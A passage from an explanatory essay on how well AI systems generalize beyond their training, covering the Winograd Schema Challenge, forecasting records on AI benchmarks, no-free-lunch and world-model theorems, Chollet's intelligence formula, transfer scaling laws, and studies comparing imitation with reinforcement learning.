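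The ordinary scores were also a poor guide to which systems would cope best. One system fell from 80.1 to 35.0, while another fell from 69.3 to 37.8 and finished ahead. The systems seem to have learned to look for text that shares words with the question, which usually works on Wikipedia paragraphs. This fault in the trained models was little evidence about how later lines of models would read.

### A test of common sense

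In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to be harder to pass with such shortcuts. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. The test includes one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. A trick such as always picking the nearest noun works for one sentence and fails for the other, so it should score about 50 percent. Levesque and his colleagues thought a system would need common sense to do much better.

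At a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no system did much better than chance. By May 2019 a system had scored 72.5 percent on the standard set of sentences, and that November another scored 90.1 percent. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) conclude that solving these problems does not show an ability to reason with common sense. Two of them helped develop the challenge, and had expected that machines would take longer to succeed and that success would mean more.

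Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for one very narrow task without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say that he was right, and he was right that a high score would not prove understanding. But developers succeeded by taking large language models that had already learned from general text and fine-tuning them on problems like those in the test, rather than by collecting tricks for pronouns.

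In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 88 percent on the same sentences without fine-tuning, although some of them had appeared in its pretraining data. So a model fine-tuned for one kind of problem and a general-purpose model got almost the same score, though GPT-3's successors went on to do many other tasks well.

### Mistakes that later models stopped making

In August 2020 Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus published questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. In another, someone needs to move a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to each other but had not worked out anything about the world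 from them.

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that even a far more powerful model could never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text anywhere explains this.

GPT-4 could answer questions like these in 2023, and they are easy for current models. A correct answer to a famous example is only weak evidence of progress, because a published mistake may end up in the next model's training data. New questions with different objects are a better test, and later models can answer ordinary variations too.

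Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 had serious gaps. But they tested only one model, so they could not tell whether such mistakes become rarer as models improve, and therefore whether the method caused the gaps. LeCun's claim was about every model trained on text, so a single model that answered correctly was enough to refute it. He may have been right that few writers explain what happens to an object on a moving table, but a model can probably learn this from the many descriptions of events that take it for granted.

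### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasts recorded in advance are a fairer test than memorable quotations. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, as he recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI tests: competition mathematics problems (MATH), multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level (MMLU), recognizing what happens in short videos, and classifying images that someone had altered to fool the system.

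| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had thought 90 percent likely. The best system had scored only 6.9 percent on MATH when the contest began. The test's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and said progress would probably require better algorithms. Google then trained a model called Minerva on a large amount of mathematical text and had it write out its solutions step by step. This was arguably the kind of improvement the creators had said was necessary, but few people expected it so soon.

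Of the four abilities, only resistance to altered images improved more slowly than forecasters expected. Jia and Liang had found a similar weakness in reading systems. Models can evidently get much better at ordinary questions without improving as much on inputs designed to fool them.

By June 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6 percent. The MATH and MMLU results both fell near the middle of the ranges Steinhardt had predicted the year before. The Hypermind forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU score. Steinhardt thought the Metaculus crowd had done about as well as he had. He thought the experts in a separate 2022 tournament had done somewhat worse, and its "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, worse still.

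Even an accurate forecast of a score would not have shown whether models were becoming more general. The 2022 gain on MATH came largely from training on mathematics. The 2023 record on MMLU came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned for the test, and Steinhardt attributes most of the improvement to scale. The MMLU result is therefore better evidence that general improvements to a model can help in many subjects at once.

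In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that level in July 2025.

More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, made a median forecast that by the end of the year the best system would succeed about half the time on programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best system at the time could manage tasks of about five hours, and the researcher had mostly extended the trend from previous years. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours.

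That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Even so, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed instead that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

Forecasters have sometimes been too optimistic. For 2025, their median prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, was 88 percent, but the result was 81 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters had expected fast progress because AI companies optimize their models for this test.

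### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that AI researchers wrongly assumed their early programs were on a continuous path to full intelligence, so that any improvement had to be progress toward it. He called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert thought the obstacle on the supposed path was giving programs common sense.

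The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in 2021. She listed four fallacies in thinking about AI, the first being that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She cited systems that people had described as steps toward something greater, including Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3.

The argument works well for Deep Blue and Watson but badly for GPT-3. Very little of Deep Blue was useful outside chess, and Watson's ranking system struggled when the answer was not already in a document. After GPT-3, OpenAI kept the same basic approach, made the models larger and added new stages of training. The successors learned to do competition mathematics and long programming tasks that GPT-3 could not. They also got much better at everyday physical questions, where Dreyfus would have expected them to get stuck.

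A defender of Dreyfus could reply that these models are still not fully general and that their progress may yet stop. That is possible, but it makes the argument very hard to test, because a critic can describe any success short of full intelligence as climbing a taller tree. Dreyfus and Mitchell were right that an impressive result need not lead to anything broader, but their argument does not help predict which results will.

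### Watson and GPT-3 as they looked at the time

An observer could have noticed differences between Watson and GPT-3 besides the quality of their answers. Anyone who judged by the answers alone would have picked Watson as the more promising system, because it beat the best human players at Jeopardy!, while GPT-3 produced text in which grape juice was deadly.

The most important difference between Watson and GPT-3 was the work needed to give each a new kind of task. Watson could answer questions on far more subjects than most people can, but answering questions was all it did. For anything else, its developers had to collect documents, add new software components and retrain its ranking of answers on sample questions with known answers. A GPT-3 user only had to describe the task or show a few examples in the prompt. The same trained network could translate a sentence, do simple arithmetic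 or continue a story, though often badly.

The systems had also improved for different reasons. Watson's core team of about 20 researchers combined more than 100 techniques and ran over 5,500 experiments in three years. In 2010 Ferrucci and colleagues reported that progress had recently slowed because the remaining problems were either very difficult or so specialized that they affected few clues. Anyone who read this before the match had good reason to expect a plateau. OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes using the same recipe as GPT-3, and the larger ones generally did better on a wide variety of tests, so it was reasonable to expect further improvement from an even larger model.

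These signs favored OpenAI's method over IBM's, but they were not conclusive and could not show how far OpenAI's method would go. Ferrucci and colleagues could point to their success on the TREC questions, which looked like evidence that Watson would adapt well. GPT-3 did worse than specialized systems on many tests, and it did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Some of its apparent flexibility may also have come from tasks in its training data. GPT-3 itself never learned to do the things its successors can do.

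## What theory says about learning beyond the training domain

The signs that favored GPT-3 over Watson were rules of thumb. Mathematical results can sometimes explain why a sign should work, or show that it cannot work without further assumptions. Most of these results describe idealized learners, so their relevance to real systems depends on which of their assumptions hold there.

### No free lunch

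In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning algorithm does equally well, on average, on cases outside its training data. With William Macready he proved a similar result for search, in which an algorithm tries one candidate solution after another. These are the no-free-lunch theorems. If real problems were like this, no learner would beat guessing on new cases, and it would be pointless to look for a system that keeps generalizing.

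Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose two learners have tried the same six kinds, found none tasty, and must predict the other two. One expects both to be bad as well, while the other, a contrarian, expects both to be tasty.

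| Truth about the two untried kinds | Errors if the learner predicts "bad, bad" | Errors if the learner predicts "tasty, tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0 | 2 |
| Bad, tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty, bad | 1 | 1 |
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of predicting also averages one error in two, whatever the first six bowls were like.

The result depends on giving the four rows equal weight, which amounts to assuming that six bad bowls tell us nothing about the seventh. The theorem therefore describes a universe in which learning is impossible. In 1996 Wolpert defended the equal weighting and argued that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that it suits the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is the one who must justify an assumption.

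In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that their main lesson is that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it actually meets. He does not take the theorems as an argument for weighting all problems equally. Even choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data has no purely logical advantage over choosing the one that does worst.

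A weaker result holds without the equal weighting. For any fixed rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This rules out a system that generalizes in every situation, but not one that generalizes across everything people want done.

### Why one method can work in many domains

Real problems are far from a random sample of possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference by the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. Real datasets compress a great deal, but at most one in 512 random bit strings has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

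Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns, even outside the domain they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the entries as pixels, and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks found solutions so compact that they could be proven to generalize to new rows. This is evidence about the breadth of the training method rather than of any single trained network, since each network still had to learn its own table.

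It is less clear why the data are simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) contrasts two views, that the world itself is simple and that people make data simple by how they classify and collect it. If the second view is right, success on carefully prepared datasets may be a poor guide to performance on messier work, such as reading the hospital records that gave Watson trouble.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the past success of simple explanations does not by itself justify relying on them for new problems, because learning from past problems which assumptions to make is itself a learning problem. They imagine creatures that must answer a new question correctly each day to survive. If the first population has equal numbers of creatures with each possible set of answers, those that survive three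 days are no more likely than chance to survive the fourth.

Their solution starts from an ideal predictor that uses every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, where length depends on the information already available. Another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the answers. No computer can run the ideal predictor, but the result makes precise the suspicion that a specialized system's advantage may come from knowledge its developers put in.

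### Chollet's formula for intelligence

Chollet tries to subtract that knowledge. His formula for a system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{G}{K+E}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching it. The sum covers every course of training $C$ that gets the system to that level, with each weighted by its probability. $G$ is how hard the task is to generalize to, $K$ is the system's built-in knowledge of the task, and $E$ is its experience. By this measure, a system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and experience to become skilled at tasks that differ more from its training.

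The last three quantities all depend on program length. Let $H(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $H(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ as input. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, and $F$ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. Let $M_t$ be the system at training step $t$, and $d_t$ the data it receives at that step.

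$$G = \frac{H(S \mid F, M_0)}{H(S)} \qquad K = \frac{H(S)-H(S \mid M_0)}{H(S)} \qquad E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \big[H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t)\big]$$

$G$ is zero if the simplest program that fits the training cases also solves the real task. Chollet gives an example in which it does not. The training cases are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next case, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the training cases and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

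Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with $G = 0.4$, and both start with $K = 0.2$. The first needs experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. The second learns less from each lesson and needs the same information repeatedly, so its experience totals 1.8 and its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.2. Both would get the same test score. If developers build in more of the solution, $K$ rises and $G$ falls, which usually lowers the ratio.

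Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a piece of data. A compression program gives only an upper limit on that program's length, and the difference between two upper limits may be too high or too low. An evaluator would also need the shortest solution to every task and the probability of every course of training. Chollet suggests a computable approximation but concedes that fully measuring built-in knowledge would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. Two language models trained on different secret data do not clearly meet that condition.

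### What a capable agent must know

Another approach is to infer what an agent must have learned from what it can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This model gives the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. An observer can recover these probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

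The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules. The agent observes the full state of the environment, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The proof applies regardless of how developers built or trained the agent.

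Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30 percent of the time. A tester can extract this probability by giving the robot a choice of goals for its next 100 pushes. It can aim for the door to open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it must signal its choice with its first move. If the robot is a perfect agent, it picks "more than 10" when $r$ is 10 and "at most 50" when $r$ is 50. As the tester raises $r$, the robot switches goals at about 30, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

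An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when $n$ is 101 and 3.4 when $n$ is 401, so making the goals about four times as long halves the maximum error. Even an agent that often fails must know its environment well if it has a reasonable chance of achieving very long goals. By contrast, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly.

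Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent violated the theorem's assumptions because it failed completely on some goals of every length. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agent mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, and proves that the agent can be less general than the original theorem required.

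The theorem covers only new goals in one environment, so a narrow system could satisfy it. A robot that can run any sequence of errands in its own warehouse would qualify, even though it might be helpless in a kitchen. Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge. If two things in the warehouse always change together because one causes the other, the robot can plan perfectly without knowing which is the cause, until someone holds one of them fixed. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses a model of its environment to plan, only that its behavior contains the information in such a model.

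### Learning skills one at a time

Another theory tries to explain how learning to predict text gives language models so many skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a small procedure like continuing a numbered sequence. They assume a model either has a piece or lacks it, and acquires the most useful pieces first. They also assume the $k$-th most used piece helps with a share of the text proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

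A model with the first $n$ pieces still predicts badly wherever predicting the text requires a later one. Adding up the shares of all the missing pieces gives an avoidable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the kind of smooth curve that real models follow as they grow. The theory can therefore explain how an ability appears suddenly while the overall loss falls steadily.

The researchers first tried this on artificial data with 500 small tasks. Each task was to say whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, each fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to fit it.

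Evidence from real models is weaker. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss fell at a rate that implied an exponent of 1.08 for how often the pieces are used. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by which weights they seemed to depend on, and got an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most individual predictions also improved gradually across several model sizes. The researchers suggest that these predictions depend on many pieces at once, but admit that learning may just be gradual. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

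If the theory is right, a language model is broad because its training text calls for many different skills, and larger models will keep acquiring rarer ones as long as the data contain enough examples of each. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. A line of models could therefore plateau when developers run out of fresh data. A model could still do an unfamiliar task by combining skills it already has, but it would not acquire a skill that its training never called for.

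### Skills that may need broad training

The theory treats skills as independent, but people usually learn simple skills before the complex ones that build on them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked in *On the creation of narrow AI* whether this dependence can make it impractical to train a good narrow system only on its specialty.

In one experiment, small networks received strings with 64 task bits. For each of four simple tasks, they had to determine whether a particular set of four bits contained an odd number of ones. A composite task required the same for all 16 bits together. When trained on all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one within two billion examples, but none of 40 did when trained on the composite task alone. This is probably because networks can solve the four simple tasks in an early layer and combine the answers in a later one. Networks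 with one hidden layer instead of two learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaZero did not need broad training either, since it became superhuman at chess by playing only chess. So broad training is necessary for some narrow skills but not others, and nobody knows how many valuable skills require it.

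Michaud and colleagues also tried to make narrow systems by removing parts of broad ones. They made a small model that predicts Python code by removing parts of a general language model and briefly retraining the rest, which took less data than training a small model from scratch. After retraining, however, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model had no separate set of Python parts to keep. They leave open whether large models are collections of many specialized circuits or run something closer to a single general algorithm. In the second case, it might be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

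### What an observer could check

The original no-free-lunch theorems describe an average over all possible worlds, which no observation can test, so they predict nothing about a particular system. Wolpert's idea of alignment is more useful. If a training method succeeds because many domains share some structure, it should also work on an unfamiliar kind of data with that structure, and when the labels are random, it should do no better than chance on new cases.

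Chollet's formula implies that systems with equal scores may learn at different speeds. An observer could give two such systems the same unfamiliar task and the same lessons, then compare how much practice each needs to reach a fixed level. The comparison would be misleading if one system had already been trained on a similar task.

Success at long and varied goals should be better evidence of an agent's generality than success at short ones. If the agent is general within its environment, its choices between either-or goals should also imply accurate probabilities. An agent that completes long tasks it has practiced, but whose choices imply wildly wrong probabilities, probably has a narrower skill. An observer would have to change the environment to learn whether the agent can cope with a new one.

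The quantization model offers a way to forecast which skills an AI system will learn next. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text, since rarer skills should appear later. A system that reliably used a skill that never helped predict its training text would be evidence against the theory, though this is hard to establish for a system trained on much of the web.

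The narrow-AI experiment suggests a more practical test, which is to remove the simpler tasks from the training data and see whether a model can still learn the complex one. If real subjects depend on each other as these tasks do, a specialist trained from scratch should stop improving on some tasks that a broadly trained model can learn, and training in one subject should sometimes make another much easier to learn.

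## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

To find out whether real subjects depend on each other in this way, researchers train a system on one domain, A, and test it on another, B. They need two comparisons to interpret the result. An identical system that skipped the training on A shows how well it would have done on B anyway, and one trained directly on B shows how much there was to gain. Together these give the share of the possible gain that transferred:

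$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score on B after training on A} - \text{score on B before}}{\text{score on B after training on B} - \text{score on B before}}$$

Suppose a model answers 40 percent of chemistry questions correctly, 50 percent after training on physics, and 60 percent after the same amount of training on chemistry. Training on physics produced half the gain that training on chemistry did, so the share that transferred is one half. A share of zero would mean that training on physics did not help with chemistry, and a negative share would mean that it made the model worse at chemistry. Few papers report this share, but readers can often calculate it.

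The weak point of this design is hidden overlap between A and B. The physics questions may include some chemistry. Both tests may use the same unusual answer format, so that a model gains on chemistry just by learning the format. And if the model read a great deal of chemistry in pretraining, training on physics may only help it use what it already knows. In all these cases the score on B does rise, but the rise is a poor predictor of how the model would do in a domain without the overlap.

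### New levels of the same game

Agents that learn a game from scratch avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter controls everything they have seen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates practically endless new levels for each game by varying the layout, the artwork and where things appear.

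Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels and then tested them on levels they had not played. With small training sets, agents in almost every game did far better on familiar levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The researchers think a varied set of levels works as an informal curriculum.

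Another of their experiments imitated older Atari games by giving the agent the same levels in the same order every time. The agent rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters put the levels in random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Larger networks also needed less practice and did better on new levels, while a small network of the kind researchers often used for Atari almost completely failed to train. In some games, agents scored about the same on old and new levels only because they played badly on both, so a small gap between the two scores is not enough to show generalization.

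The Procgen results make it more likely that the Breakout agents failed when the paddle was shifted because of their narrow training, not their algorithm. The same algorithm can produce an agent that fails on new levels or one that handles them, depending on how many levels it trains on. A failed transfer is therefore good evidence that a trained agent is narrow but poor evidence that its training method is. Success on Procgen is modest evidence of breadth, because new levels of a familiar game test only what Chollet calls local generalization.

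### How much data pretraining replaces

Practice in the target domain is often expensive. OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube mostly in simulation because practice on the real hand costs far more. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) cite this difference in cost as one reason for measuring transfer in units of data. They asked how much less Python code a language model needs if it has already trained on English text.

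They trained models of many sizes on Python alone, and others on English first and then on Python. If a pretrained model that saw one million characters of Python predicts new code as well as an untrained model of the same size that saw 101 million, pretraining was worth 100 million characters. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that it follows a simple formula:

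$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python in fine-tuning and $N$ is, roughly, the number of weights in the model. For pretraining on English, the fitted constants were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. A model with 100 million weights that gets one million characters of Python should then have

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times (10^6)^{0.18} \times (10^8)^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 12.0 \times 1{,}096 \approx 250 \text{ million}$$

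So pretraining on English was worth about 250 times as much Python as the model saw. With ten million characters of Python, $D_T$ rises only to about 380 million, or 38 times the Python the model saw. Making the model ten times as large increases $D_T$ more, by a factor of $10^{0.38}$, or about 2.4. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the constants became $k = 210{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.096$, which raises $D_T$ in the first example to about 870 million characters.

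These are fitted averages and can be far off in a single case. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the paper's chart shows that pretraining is worth about 1,000 times that much Python, but the formula gives 475 times.

The exponent $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ measures how well a type of network generalizes in the target domain, while $\alpha$ measures how close the two domains are. If they are right, a few small experiments could measure one kind of generality. But they used only one target domain and one type of network, so they had barely begun to test whether $\beta$ is constant. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later dropped the conversion into effective data and directly modeled how the loss depends on the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning.

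Web text contains some Python, so the training and test domains may overlap. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3 percent of the English data. To check whether stray Python explained this, the researchers mixed in another 0.3 percent. If the original data had already contained that much, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it grew by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

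The check does not settle whether stray Python produced the original result. The added Python was worth about three and a half times its own volume. If stray Python was worth as much, an amount below 0.1 percent could have been enough.

Pretraining can also hurt performance. The formula holds only while Python is scarce. When Python was plentiful, small models pretrained on English ended up worse than small models trained only on Python, and they did not catch up even with far more data. Broad pretraining is most valuable in domains where training data is scarce, which are also the domains where a specialist is hard to train.

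### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Predicting Python means continuing text. To make models answer questions and act, developers mostly fine-tune them by reinforcement learning or by imitation. In imitation, which researchers often call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked examples.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed the visual input, such as the color of the cards. Both methods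 started from the same model, Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some initial imitation training, and used the same amount of computing power.

| Training | Test | Score before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards count as 10 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Compass directions | Left and right | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
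| Black cards, shown as images | Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Street views of New York | Street views of other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The model trained by imitation did worse than before in every test. Its score of 1.3 percent on left and right is so low that it probably kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, rather than losing its ability to navigate. Reinforcement learning helped every time, though by only 3.5 points when the card values changed. But it could not restore the performance of a model that had already trained by imitation for too long, and it failed without any imitation training because the starting model did not follow instructions well enough to earn rewards.

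The changed rules are still close to the originals. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested larger differences between training and test. They trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics. One copy imitated long solutions written by a larger model, and another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each type.

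| Tests | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medical questions | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense about time, and spotting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

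The two copies were four points apart in mathematics but 32 points apart on the everyday tasks. The researchers found the same pattern across more than 20 published models. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it changes the model less and disturbs fewer of its other skills.

The model scored 10.7 percent on the planning test before training, and all the copies scored between 65 and 70 percent after training only on mathematics, regardless of the training method. This jump suggests that the original model could already do much of the planning but did not answer in the form the test required.

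This also distorts the measure Huan and colleagues use, which divides the relative gain in other domains by the relative gain in mathematics. Another copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, scored 741.5 on this index, while the copy trained by reinforcement scored 79.6. The imitating copy's index was high because it had improved so little in mathematics and so much on the planning test, even though it had become worse on two of the four tests used to calculate its index.

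### Objections to the contrast

Several groups have since argued that imitation did badly because the experimenters set up its training poorly. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame fixed prompts. If the instructions never vary in training, a model doesn't learn to use them, and it keeps following the old rule when they change. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked solutions, and that Huan and colleagues trained fairly briefly.

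Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that the usual comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation also gives the two methods different amounts of data. In their setup, a model trained by reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at each problem and learns from all of them, while a model trained by imitation typically gets one correct solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

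Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one solution per problem. It came close with about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number that reinforcement learning had seen. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts allowed it to match reinforcement learning, perhaps because a solution with the wrong final answer still contains good steps. The best mixture of sources did better than reinforcement learning.

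The researchers think larger sets help because they contain rare ways of solving a problem. They asked a language model to label the methods in the solutions, and it identified 138, most of them uncommon. Sets with more solutions per problem included more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on those sets used these methods more on the other tasks.

This weakens but doesn't reverse the claim that reinforcement learning generalizes and imitation does not. Ninety percent of the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitating model's result still depended on someone running reinforcement learning first.

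Some of the scores also measure something other than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7 percent. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent, far below chance. That copy must have given answers in a form the scoring program could not read, or given no answers at all.

Narrow imitation can damage a closely related skill. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by imitation to disprove false mathematical statements with counterexamples. Every statement in the training set was false. Before this training, the model recognized 27 percent of true theorems as true, and afterward it recognized none. It had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample for any statement.

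Further training with reinforcement learning, still only on false statements, fixed this, but how well depended on the reward. A model rewarded only for complete success recognized 65 percent of true theorems, while one that also got partial credit recognized 34 percent. Both disproved about half of the false statements in the main test, so models with similar scores in the training domain again differed greatly just outside it.

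Whether a developer used imitation or reinforcement learning is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a model will generalize. Varied prompts, varied solutions and a reward that the model cannot earn with a superficial attempt all seem to matter, and an observer cannot tell from the training method alone whether any of them were present.

### From conversation to mathematics and back

Most of these studies train on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Responses to open-ended requests, such as travel recommendations, cannot be checked this way, so developers score each whole response with a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers. Comparisons between the two kinds of training usually change both the questions and the reward, so they cannot show which one caused a difference in the results.

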